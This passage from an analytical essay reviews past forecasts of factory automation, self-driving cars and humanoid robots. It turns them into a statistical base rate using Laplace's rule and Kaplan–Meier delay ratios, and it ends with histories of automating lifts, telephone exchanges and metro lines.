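Baudin criticises the Delphi method as "subjective group-think" and points out that the panel imagined one central computer running everything. Small computers were already taking over individual machines by 1975. The group-think criticism matters for a base rate because the panel's forecasts of 24 events, like Musk's repeated dates, are not independent.

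Merchant looked back on the effort three decades later in *Manufacturing* (Merchant, Dornfeld and Wright, 2005), which calls it a "long, frustrating struggle" in which only a few pioneering companies initially gained the full benefits. Excellent engineering was necessary but not enough, and Merchant and his coauthors think manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s made a serious mistake by concentrating on technology at the expense of the people who had to work with it.

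The US Society of Manufacturing Engineers and the University of Michigan ran similar surveys in the late 1970s. Their experts expected automation to replace 20% of the labour in final car assembly by 1985 and half the labour in assembling small components by 1988. They also expected robots with better senses to approximate human ability in assembly by 1990. Robots still don't have that ability, and people do most of the final assembly of cars.

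Two further surveys show how quickly experts' predicted dates can change. In 1977, the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) asked researchers, robot makers and users when robots with various senses would be on sale. It repeated the survey in November 1979.

| Sense | Average date given in 1977 | Average date given in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1977 | 1980 |
| Force along one axis | 1979 | 1980 |
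| Force along several axes | 1981 | 1983 |
| Detecting a nearby part without contact | 1978 | 1980 |
| Seeing edges, holes and corners | 1978 | 1981 |
| Recognising shapes | 1983 | 1984 |

In a little over two years, the forecast dates slipped by an average of two years, so the sensors were hardly any closer. Part of the shift may come from a change in the question, since the 1979 survey asked when robots would have these senses at a price users could justify. But factory owners would have considered the price anyway.

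At the 1977 workshop, robot makers also thought robots might assemble small parts economically within two to five years, and researchers at the University of Rhode Island expected that in five years a robot picking jumbled parts out of a bin would be competitive for some jobs. *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (Ayres and Miller, 1981) still called bin picking trivially easy for humans and exceedingly difficult for a robot. Commercial bin-picking systems became available in the 2000s, about 20 years later than forecast.

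### General Motors in the 1980s

General Motors made the largest early attempt to put robots into car plants. In 1980 it had 302 robots. Welding robots were the largest group, at 138, and only 17 robots worked in assembly. GM planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990, including 5,000 for assembly, most of which it would install after 1985. In 1982, it set up a joint company with Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, to supply robots.

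Welding robots worked well because car bodies reach them in a known position and each weld is in the same place on every body. Assembly was much harder to automate. At GM's new Lansing plant in 1986, according to the Association for Manufacturing Excellence, 220 robots worked on the bodies and only 7 on the chassis. In the chassis department, automatic vehicles carried cars between stations, but each operator could stop a car to correct a problem.

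Some of the new plants had trouble even with the easier jobs. At GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, press reports described painting robots that sprayed each other instead of the cars. Engineers had to debug hundreds of machines at once, and a fault in any of them could stop the line. GM cut its robot orders in 1986, although it needed to buy robots faster to meet its target.

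GM also had a plant that did well without much new technology. In 1984, GM and Toyota reopened a factory in Fremont, California, with fairly ordinary equipment and many of its former workers. MIT researchers found that Fremont needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, compared with 31 at GM's plant in Framingham and 16 at a Toyota plant in Japan. Framingham was an old plant, so the comparison doesn't measure what robots achieved, but it does show that GM could save a great deal of labour by organising the work differently. That made an expensive robot programme harder to justify.

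### Unattended production at Fanuc

Fanuc had much more success with a narrower job. At its factory near Mount Fuji, which opened in the early 1980s, machine tools cut parts for robots and other products overnight while one person watched from a control room. A day shift prepared the work and did the assembly. The plant achieved restricted service for machining and became the best-known example of lights-out production.

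It worked because Fanuc removed most of the surprises beforehand. Ayres, drawing on the manufacturing researchers Paul Wright and David Bourne, lists the conditions for unattended machining there:

- Tolerances were no tighter than 0.002 inches, about 0.05 mm.
- People had already run and corrected each program many times.
- Engineers avoided shapes that were difficult to cut and chose cautious speeds.
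- Workers had prepared the tools, the supply of parts and the fixtures that hold the parts.

Fanuc later extended unattended work to assembly. Since 2001, its robots have reportedly been able to build other robots for up to 30 days without supervision, at a rate of about 50 a day. The advantages are much the same as for unattended work overnight. Fanuc designs the product, the robots that assemble it and their controls, so it can change a part that its robots find hard to handle. Few manufacturers have that much control over all three.

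Japan's government had a larger plan than Fanuc's. Merchant reported that it wanted a prototype factory by about 1980 that would build machines with around ten workers instead of the usual 700 to 800 (Nevins and Merchant, 1974). The factory would cost more than $100 million, a third of it for software. The government replaced the plan with a smaller research programme, which tested a pilot plant in the early 1980s. Fanuc succeeded by choosing parts that suited unattended machines, whereas the national plan was meant to cover all the work of a machine factory.

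### Tesla's Model 3 line

Thirty years after GM, Tesla tried to automate the part of car production that GM had found hardest. Musk wanted robots and conveyors to do nearly all the work on the Model 3, because he thought people would limit the speed of the line. In the summer of 2017, Tesla said it would be building 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of the year, but it built 2,425 in the entire last quarter.

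The battery line in Nevada was one of the main bottlenecks. Tesla had to rework the line's automation, and in the meantime employees assembled some of the battery modules by hand. In the California car plant, the conveyor network that brought parts to the line worked so badly that Tesla removed it.

One Tesla robot placed fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. It often failed to pick up a mat or put it in the wrong place, because the soft mats changed shape when gripped. After spending months automating this step, Tesla compared the noise in cars with and without the mats, found no difference and stopped using them.

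In April 2018, Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla added a simpler assembly line in a large tent, with more people and less machinery, and reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June. This was six months late, a short delay compared with others in this record. However, Tesla caught up by abandoning much of the automation, and judging the forecast only by the number of cars would miss that more important failure.

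### Dark factories and humanoid robots today

China has most of the plants that companies now describe as dark factories. An early example was Changying Precision Technology's phone-parts plant in Dongguan. In 2015, the company reported that robots had let it cut the workforce from 650 to 60, and its manager thought 20 might be enough. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can run around the clock without production workers. Technicians still maintain the equipment, so if Xiaomi's account is accurate, the factory is in restricted service.

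Companies usually publicise the share of steps they have automated, which is a poor guide to how many people still work there. If a line has 100 steps and machines do 95 of them, the other five may each still need a worker on every shift. A head count for the whole site, including contractors who repair the robots, would be much more useful for scoring a forecast.

Most factories have far more people than robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 162 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide in 2023, or one for every 62 people. The figure had more than doubled in seven years. South Korea, the leader, had 1,012, or about one for every ten. In 2024, factories installed 542,000 robots, more than half of them in China. These figures fit poorly with Ayres's forecast that direct factory labour would become insignificant before the second or third decade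 of this century, although they do not measure how many robots work unattended. US factories alone still employ more than eight million production workers.

Humanoid robots are meant to take over jobs designed for human bodies, so that owners don't have to rebuild their plants. So far they mostly do simple handling. In 2025, the robot maker Figure reported that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, placing them in a fixture for other robots to weld. This work is useful, but it is close to what industrial robots were already doing in the 1980s, and it does not include assembling flexible parts.

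Forecasts for humanoid robots have the same problem as earlier ones. In January 2025, Musk expected several thousand of Tesla's Optimus robots to be doing useful work by the end of the year. A year later, he said Tesla was not yet using them in its factories to any significant extent. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed humanoids will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He doesn't say how he will measure dexterity, so people could dispute the result even if it clearly improves.

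Factory managers disagree about what their companies will do by 2040, and their answers depend heavily on where they work, according to a survey reported in Assembly Magazine.

| Region | Will prefer dark factories for new buildings | Will use humanoid robots as standard in assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 74% | 72% |
| China | 53% | 65% |
| United States | 29% | 35% |
| Europe | 20% | 21% |

The managers are forecasting their own companies' choices, which they can influence. But wanting a dark factory is easier than getting one to work, as GM's purchasing plans showed.

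### Why some steps kept people

High volumes made it worthwhile to automate a fixed sequence of steps. Ayres gives the example of a V8 engine block, which needed 600 machining operations. In 1975, a mass-production plant could do them with one minute of labour for about $25. Skilled machinists in a small workshop would have needed 600 minutes and at least $2,500. The plant's machinery drilled many holes at once, but a plant built for eight-cylinder engines could not switch to six-cylinder ones.

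Programmable machines reduced this problem by taking over one part of the machinist's job at a time. Ayres reproduces a comparison from 1976, condensed here:

| Step | Conventional machine | Numerically controlled machine | Machine that changes its own tools | Flexible manufacturing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set speeds and control the cut | Person | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Choose tools and order the cuts | Person | Person | Computer | Computer |
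| Load, fix in place and unload the part | Person | Person | Person | Computer |

Cutting was the easiest step to automate because a clamped block of metal doesn't move. Loading required a machine to find, grip and position the part, so people kept that job longest. Ayres notes that even in the smaller flexible systems of the 1980s, people did most of the setup and loading.

Factories still needed people for changeovers because a new part seldom comes out right the first time. According to figures Ayres cites, a new part typically had a 20% chance of being outside its tolerances in the 6th to 15th copies and a 10% chance in the next ten. A machinist had to find the cause and correct the program or the fixture. A factory that makes a million copies can spread this work over all of them, but one that makes 20 is still making corrections when the run ends.

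Repairs involve similar judgement. One tool could last four times as long as another from the same batch, and machinists noticed trouble from the colour of the metal chips, the sound of the cutter or the smell of hot oil. Wright and Bourne expected that by 2010 unattended machines would be able to diagnose and recover from errors. Machine tools can now detect a broken cutter and switch to a spare, but people still deal with unfamiliar faults. Ayres thought 2010 was probably too early. After decades of work, computers still could not beat the best chess players, and he did not expect them to replace skilled machinists before they could. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but factories still employ machinists.

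Much of the difficulty in automating assembly comes from the parts. Ayres and Miller explained in 1981 that robots needed a complete description of a task in advance, which is impossible when pieces of cloth have to fit together or a part arrives damaged. Wiring, hoses and seals in a car pose a similar problem. Better cameras and learning software have weakened this limit by making robots less dependent on exact positions. But a person may still cost less than the robot, its programming and the stoppages when it fails.

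### The forecasts in one table

The rules are the same as for road vehicles. The table leaves out forecasts without dates, robot sales targets and the survey about 2040.

| Forecaster | Made | Due | Event | Test | Outcome | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960–65 | 1985 | Machines can do any work a person can | Unrestricted autonomy | Missed | Open, 41 |
| CIRP panel | 1971 | 1980 | Software for every step in making a part is in wide use | None | Missed | Open, 46 |
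| CIRP panel | 1971 | 1985 | Complete plants run automatically (one narrow plant is enough) | Restricted service | Xiaomi's phone factory, 2024, by its own account | 39 |
| Same forecast | 1971 | 1985 | Same event, including repairs and changeovers | Unassisted service | Missed | Open, 41 |
| CIRP panel | 1971 | 1990 | Most new machine tools belong to linked systems | None | Missed | Open, 36 |
| Japan's government | By 1974 | 1980 | Machine factory with about ten workers | Restricted service | Replaced by a smaller pilot plant | Open, 46 |
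| Society of Manufacturing Engineers survey | Late 1970s | 1985 | Automation replaces 20% of labour in final car assembly | None | Missed | Open, 41 |
| Same survey | Late 1970s | 1990 | Robots approximate human ability in assembly | Unrestricted autonomy, for assembly only | Missed | Open, 36 |
| University of Rhode Island | 1977 | 1982 | Robots pick jumbled parts from bins economically | Restricted service | Commercial systems in the 2000s | About 20 |
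| Wright and Bourne | 1988 | 2010 | Unattended machine tools recover from errors | Restricted service | They recover from some faults | Partly met |
| Ayres | 1988 | 2020, on the latest reading | Direct factory labour becomes insignificant | None | Missed | Open, 6 |
| Tesla | 2017 | End of 2017 | 5,000 Model 3s a week | None | June 2018, with less automation than planned | Half a year |
| Brooks | 2025 | No earlier than 2036 | Humanoids approach the dexterity of human hands | Not specified | Has not happened | Not yet due |

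## How to turn the record into a base rate

Of the 15 usable forecasts of restricted service in the four tables, none came true on time and eight came true late. A new forecast of this kind therefore has perhaps a 5–10% chance of coming true on time, although the chance could be close to 30%. Recent forecasts about road vehicles typically took about twice as long to come true as the forecaster allowed.

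### From 48 rows to 15 forecasts

The tables have 48 rows, many of which can't be counted together. A scorer can calculate a usable base rate in five steps.

1. Code each forecast by test. In 21 rows the forecast names no test or doesn't require autonomy (the delivery of the first Orca, for example), so these rows drop out. Of the other 27, 5 concern a demonstration, 18 restricted service, 1 unassisted service and 3 unrestricted autonomy.
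2. Merge repeats by one forecaster. Musk's 2015 and 2019 forecasts of restricted service were about the same product, so only the earlier one stays. The two readings of NASA's lunar-factory study become one forecast, due in 2000.
3. Mark open forecasts, and set aside any that are not yet due, such as Rolls-Royce's for 2030.
4. Count the forecasts that came true on time, those that came true late and those still open.
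5. State how far chance and copying could have moved the result.

The forecast by Metaculus users must also be excluded, because a 35% chance is not a prediction that the event will happen. Christiano's forecast can stay because he gave a 60% chance. That leaves 23 forecasts.

| Test | Forecasts due | On time | Late | Partly met | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
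| Restricted service | 15 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Unassisted service | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrestricted autonomy | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the four forecasts of demonstrations succeeded, but two of those three were made a few weeks and about a year ahead. With only four cases, the 95% range for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The partly met forecast is Wright and Bourne's, about machine tools that recover from errors. Counting it as half a success would raise the success rate for restricted service from 0% to 3%.

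### What a run of misses can tell us

Brooks's chart of executives' promises about self-driving cars is the simplest case. Of the 18 forecasts that have come due, none were met. The observed hit rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If one in 20 such forecasts came true, 18 misses in a row would still happen 40% of the time.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate a rate from a run like this. Suppose that, before looking at the record, we consider every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance of 18 independent misses is (1 − *p*)¹⁸. If we weight each possible rate by that chance and take the average, we get:

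∫ *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁸ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)¹⁸ d*p* = 1/380 ÷ 1/19 = 1/20

The estimate is therefore 5%. For any record, the rule is to add one to the successes and two to the cases:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

With so few cases, the starting assumption affects the estimate. A common alternative gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. It adds a half to the number of successes and one to the number of cases, which gives 0.5 ÷ 19, or about 3%.

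To find an upper bound, we can ask how high the success rate could be before 18 straight misses became very unlikely. If we take "very unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%, the bound is where

(1 − *p*)¹⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.15

A rate above 15% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

Both calculations treat the 18 forecasts as independent, but the executives were talking about one technology and may have shared one mistake. A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that a group is worth is:

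effective cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.15, 18 forecasts are equivalent to about 5 independent ones. Laplace's rule then gives 1/7, or 14%, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Collecting more forecasts would hardly help, because at that correlation even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than seven independent ones.

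A scorer can't estimate *ρ* from the record, since all 18 forecasts had the same outcome, and has to judge it from how much the forecasters had in common. In the restricted-service class, eight of the 15 forecasts are about road vehicles and date from 2012 to 2021. If those eight count as two independent cases, the whole class counts as nine.

| Record, with no successes on time | Laplace's estimate | 95% upper bound |
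|---|---|---|
| Brooks's 18, if independent | 1/20 = 5% | 15% |
| Brooks's 18, if worth 5 | 1/7 = 14% | 45% |
| Restricted-service class, 15 if independent | 1/17 = 6% | 18% |
| Restricted-service class, if worth 9 | 1/11 = 9% | 28% |

Correlation among the errors makes the estimates less pessimistic only for forecasts that don't share the same mistake. Someone judging another robotaxi promise in 2018 should have given the other executives' errors nearly full weight, because whatever delayed their cars was likely to delay that one too. The 18 misses count for much less in a forecast about mining robots.

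### How late the forecasts were

A hit rate treats a forecast that was a month late like one that was 40 years late. The delay ratio separates them:

delay ratio = time from forecast to event ÷ time the forecast allowed

A delay ratio of 1 means that the event happened on the predicted date, and a ratio of 2 means that it took twice as long as predicted. Bel Geddes's forecast for 1960 was 65 years late, and Musk's for 2018 was seven years late. Their delay ratios are much closer, about 4.1 and 3.4, because Bel Geddes was looking two decades ahead.

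| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2015: full autonomy in about three years | 3 years | 10.25 years, to January 2026 | 3.4 |
| Brin of Google, September 2012: rides for ordinary people within five years | 5 years | 8.1 years, to October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Christiano, April 2016: ride services in 10 US cities by July 2023 | 7.25 years | 9.8 years, to February 2026 | 1.4 |

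Choosing the end dates takes some judgement. Tesla first carried passengers in Austin with no employee in the car on 22 January 2026, but its head of AI said that only "a few" vehicles would run that way, according to Claims Journal (2026). For Christiano's bet, a reasonable end date is 24 February (Associated Press, 2026), when Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, bringing the company to 10 metropolitan areas. According to EVMagz, riders in the four new cities needed an invitation at first, so a strict judge might wait until September, when Waymo reached 14 cities. That would change the ratio only from 1.36 to 1.43.

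The choice of statement can matter far more than the end date. According to Transport Topics, Musk said repeatedly in 2025 that Tesla would offer unsupervised rides before the end of the year. For one such statement in September 2025, the ratio is about 1.2 if the first rides without a monitor fulfilled the forecast. It is about 3 if the forecast required the whole Austin fleet to run without monitors, which seems to have happened by August 2026. In October 2014, Musk had predicted that a car whose owner could sleep during the trip would take nine years. If the Austin taxis counted as such a car, the ratio for that forecast would be 1.25. A scorer should therefore decide which statement represents a forecaster before calculating any ratios.

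### Including the forecasts that are still open

Averaging the delays of only those forecasts that have come true gives too low a figure, because the shortest delays end first. Japan's plan for a machine factory with about ten workers has already taken eight times as long as the government allowed. This is one of the longest delays in the record, but the average leaves it out because the plan is still unfulfilled.

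Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know how long these patients have survived so far, but not how long they will live. In 1958, Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that uses this partial information, and it works equally well for forecasts. Each open forecast counts as "still waiting" up to its present delay ratio and then leaves the calculation. Whenever a forecast comes true, we multiply the share still waiting by (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasts under observation at that point.

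As a small example, five of the eight forecasts of restricted service on the road since 2012 have come true and three are still open. When only the year of a forecast is known, the calculation starts in the middle of that year.

| Delay ratio | What happened | Under observation just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Christiano's 10 cities came true | 8 | 7/8 = 88% |
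| 1.5 | Aurora's driverless trucks came true | 7 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 1.6 | Brin's rides came true | 6 | 75% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 1.9 | Ford's taxi fleet is still open | 5 | 63% |
| 2.0 | GM's driverless taxis came true | 4 | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
| 2.1 | Baidu's car sales and Lyft's driverless majority are still open | 3 | 47% |
| 3.4 | Musk's full autonomy came true | 1 | 0% |

The share of forecasts still unfulfilled falls below half at a ratio of 2.0, so the median forecast took twice as long as predicted. Among the five completed forecasts alone, the median is 1.6. The mean is 2.0 for the completed forecasts and about 2.5 when the open ones are included. At these rates, a service that a company promises to deliver in five years would be about as likely to arrive after the tenth year as before it.

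Eight forecasts can't support a precise figure. The usual formula for the standard error of the 47% is:

0.47 × √(1/56 + 1/42 + 1/30 + 1/12) ≈ 0.19

Each fraction under the root is 1 ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)) for one of the four forecasts that had come true by then. The 95% range for the share of forecasts still unfulfilled at a ratio of 2 is therefore roughly 10% to 83%, and correlation between the forecasts would widen it.

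The last row is also misleading. The share drops to zero only because Musk's forecast was the last one under observation when it came true, not because every forecast comes true by a ratio of 3.4. The method assumes open forecasts have the same prospects as the others with equally long delays, but Ford and Lyft have given up developing their own systems. If we assume instead that the three open forecasts will never come true, the share still waiting never falls below 3/8, or 38%, and the median lies between 2.0 and 3.4.

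### The same forecasts under other tests

Seven of those eight road forecasts concern passenger cars, and the table scores them in four ways.

| What counts as success | True by the forecaster's date | True by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any company has given a demonstration | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Any company offers restricted service in any city | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Restricted service, and the particular event the forecaster described | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
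| The same event as unassisted service | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The perfect score in the top row is worth very little because it rests on Google's driverless ride in Austin in October 2015, which had already happened when Christiano, Ford, Lyft and GM made their forecasts. The four successes in the next row all depend on Waymo's service near Phoenix.

The most useful row depends on the decision. A city planning for driverless traffic may not care whose cars arrive, so it can use the looser count of 4 in 7. A supplier contracted to build parts for one company's taxis needs the stricter row, in which nobody was on time.

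### Why general studies found higher success rates

Studies of technology forecasts in general have found success rates from 14% to 87%. Kott and Perconti (2018) reported some of the highest in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article and a war novel. Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army rated how far each had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about physical technologies, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65, and those about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87.

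The standard for judging forecasts was lenient. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built the system and had qualified it in tests, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. This threshold lies somewhere between demonstration and restricted service. Most of the judges rated the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned as entirely true. But Congress's goal for unmanned combat vehicles failed badly, because it required a large part of the fleet to be unmanned, not just one working system.

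Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, were much stricter about dates. According to Kott and Perconti, their rule was that the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast succeeded if the event took 7 to 13 years, a delay ratio of 0.7 to 1.3. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did. All eight road forecasts would also fail this test, although Christiano's came close to passing.

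A third study, Albright's (2002) *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. A panel of eight rated the forecasts on a five-point scale, and about 45% were accurate. Accuracy was around 80% for computing and communications and below 50% for other fields. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of the list to come true, so they were far too confident.

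| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | The system exists somewhere by the date | 76% on average; 65% physical, 87% information |
| Fye and colleagues | 310, various dates | The event happens close to the date, neither early nor late | About 38% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | The panel considers it a good prediction that has come true | 45% overall; about 80% in computing and communications |
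| The restricted-service class | 15, for 1960–2023 | Regular use with nobody at the controls by the date | 0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study treats time. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so early arrivals counted as successes and long-range forecasts had 20 or 30 years to come true. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, an early arrival can count as a failure, so the same long-range forecasts could score well in one study and badly in the other.

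The kind of technology matters too. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising steadily and its costs falling. A self-driving car is partly an information technology and partly a physical one, so neither of Kott and Perconti's averages fits it well. A high score may also only mean that the forecasts were easy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that such studies rarely have a baseline, such as what ordinary educated people would have said at the time. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in a larger follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues, six of eight forecasting methods beat a random guess, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the original study's model of random guessing.

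Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. The record of autonomous machines fits this result well. In the restricted-service class, more than half of the events happened, but all of those happened late.

Two other results don't match this record well. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest. If early and late arrivals were equally common, the chance of seeing no early arrivals in 15 independent forecasts would be 1 in 32,768. Full autonomy may really be harder to predict than the robotic technologies in their sample, but some of the gap probably comes from how people collect forecasts about autonomy.

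### Errors that spoil the count

Famous failures are much easier to find than quiet successes. Suppose engineers make 100 forecasts and 40 come true. If a collector hears about half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, the collection will contain 30 failures and 4 successes, and the hit rate will look like 12% instead of 40%. The four tables have this fault because they draw heavily on promises that people remember for having failed. The remedy is to choose the documents first and then score every forecast in them. The follow-up study did this, extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, but the researchers could check only 1,055 of them against later evidence.

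Sales talk may also lower the hit rate. Nine of the 15 forecasts of restricted service came from companies with something to sell or promote. The other six came from Christiano, Heer, the CIRP panel, Japan's government, the University of Rhode Island, and Wright and Bourne. None of these six clearly came true on time either, so sales talk can't be the whole explanation. Six is a very small sample, though. Laplace's rule gives 1/8, or 13%, with an upper bound of 39%. These figures are probably a better starting point for judging a considered expert forecast than Brooks's 18 executives.

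Collections also tend to leave out forecasts that something would not happen. The table of road vehicles, for example, records Christiano's failure but no successes for the people who bet against him. Kott and Perconti's list includes at least five such forecasts, which is another reason for its high score. It contains both a forecast that combat aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and a forecast that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons.

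Forecasts that something will happen no earlier than a given date need careful scoring, because an early date is easy to get right. Brooks predicted that a special lane where driverless cars communicate and travel close together would open no earlier than 2024, and he marked this as correct when 2023 ended without one. He would also have been correct if he had said 2020. Such successes tell us little about a sceptic's skill unless the event happens and we can see how close the date was.

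Forecasters can also grade themselves too generously. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, puts the accuracy of the author and some colleagues at about 67%, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. The author calls Albright's results "a little cold water". The forecasts were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but grading by a panel with no stake in the answer is safer.

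Definitions also change between the time a forecast is made and the time it is scored. When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, "flying car" meant a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly. People now use the term for electric helicopters that carry passengers between fixed landing sites. He expects "humanoid robot" to change in the same way, as manufacturers replace legs with wheels and hands with simple grippers but keep the name. A scorer who applies the new meaning to an old forecast may record a success for a machine the forecaster never had in mind. It is safer to write down what the words meant on the day of the forecast and score any later meaning separately.

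## Where human operators were removed and where they stayed

Passenger lifts, telephone exchanges and some railways lost their human operators, usually decades after the automatic machinery first worked. Airliners and most metro trains still have operators. Collections of famous forecasts largely omit little-noticed successes such as the automatic lift, but only cases in which the operators were eventually removed can show how long they stayed after machines could do their work. A fair count also has to include jobs that still have an operator, just as it has to include forecasts that are still open.

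The finished cases count as full autonomy if the definition allows restricted service. Most do not count if the definition requires service without human help, because people still free passengers from stuck lifts and watch driverless trains from control rooms.

### Passenger lifts

A lift attendant opened and closed the doors, started the car and stopped it level with each floor. Push buttons first made attendants unnecessary in private houses. In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, the architectural historian Lee Gray describes a design that Andrew Coyle patented in 1892, in which one press sent the car to the chosen floor. A switch in the car's floor detected the passenger's weight and disabled the buttons on the landings, so the lift could serve only one person or group at a time. This would suit a house but not an office building, where many people want a lift at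 once.

In 1925, engineers at the lift maker Otis filed patents for systems in which several cars shared the calls. One version, filed in February, stopped automatically at the right floors but relied on an operator to press the buttons, work the doors and start the car. Another, filed in May, needed no operator. According to Elevator World, the many extra switches on the February control panel suggest that the inventors were reluctant to leave large buildings without an operator. Some later lifts had "dual control", which Gray describes as using an operator at rush hour and running automatically at quiet times.

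In *The Evolution of Elevators*, Nichols (2018), an Otis engineer, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. He must mean the first in a large building, since houses had them much earlier. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that another of its new systems made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. The system sent more cars up in the morning and down at closing time. It cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators, and owners no longer had to pay attendants.

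The Census Bureau counted about 87,000 lift operators in the United States in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Popular accounts often attribute the decline to a 1945 strike by New York's lift operators, which kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes, according to Gizmodo. The strike gave owners a reason to want automatic lifts, but they did not get rid of operators straight away, as they had to wait for a system that could handle the morning rush.

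Passengers also had to get used to lifts without operators. Gray says people walked into an empty lift, looked around and walked straight out to ask where the operator was. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* recounts that manufacturers added recorded voices to help them.

One forecast from this period was nearly right. In 1963, the president of the operators' union expected the lift operator to be "a thing of the past" in New York within a decade, according to a news report reposted by Realtime1960s (1963). He said that the number of operators in the city had already fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. A few New York buildings kept attendants long after 1973, but the job had almost disappeared. He already had figures showing the decline, which made its end much easier to predict than its start would have been.

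### Telephone exchanges

Early telephone callers gave a number to an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, and a public exchange in La Porte, Indiana, was using his system by 1892. AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, opened its first dial exchange in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978.

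Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why this took so long. AT&T's early tests of automatic switches saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. By 1917 the machines were good enough for the company to recommend them for big cities, where manual switching had become very complicated. A network with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion:

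45,000 × 44,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.01 billion

AT&T was also running short of suitable operators, and its engineers expected the machines to cut the number it needed by 70–80%.

Besides connecting calls, the operators timed them, wrote out the bills, helped people who had the wrong number and dealt with emergencies. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, billing and buildings, and teach the public to dial. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial to let them dial the start of the name.

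Small towns had much less to gain. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some dial service, but only 7% of those outside the top 500 did. Dial telephones made up 32% of AT&T's total in 1930 and 60% in 1940. A congressional hearing was told in 1940 that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took another 38. State-owned telephone services abroad were no faster. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991.

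Telephone operators were still employed after callers began to dial their own calls. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that mechanisation eliminated most of the jobs it affected, and that the women who held them were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later. Yet the number of operators in the country rose from about 214,000 in 1940 to 420,000 in 1970, according to census figures. Many of them worked on long-distance calls or at the private switchboards of offices and hotels. A forecast that machines would connect local calls came true decades before a forecast of no telephone operators could have.

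### Metro lines and ore trains

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. The operator in the cab closes the doors and presses two buttons to start the train. In 1983, Lille in northern France opened a metro with no operator on board. Its engineers had designed the line for this from the beginning, with platform-edge doors that keep people off the track.

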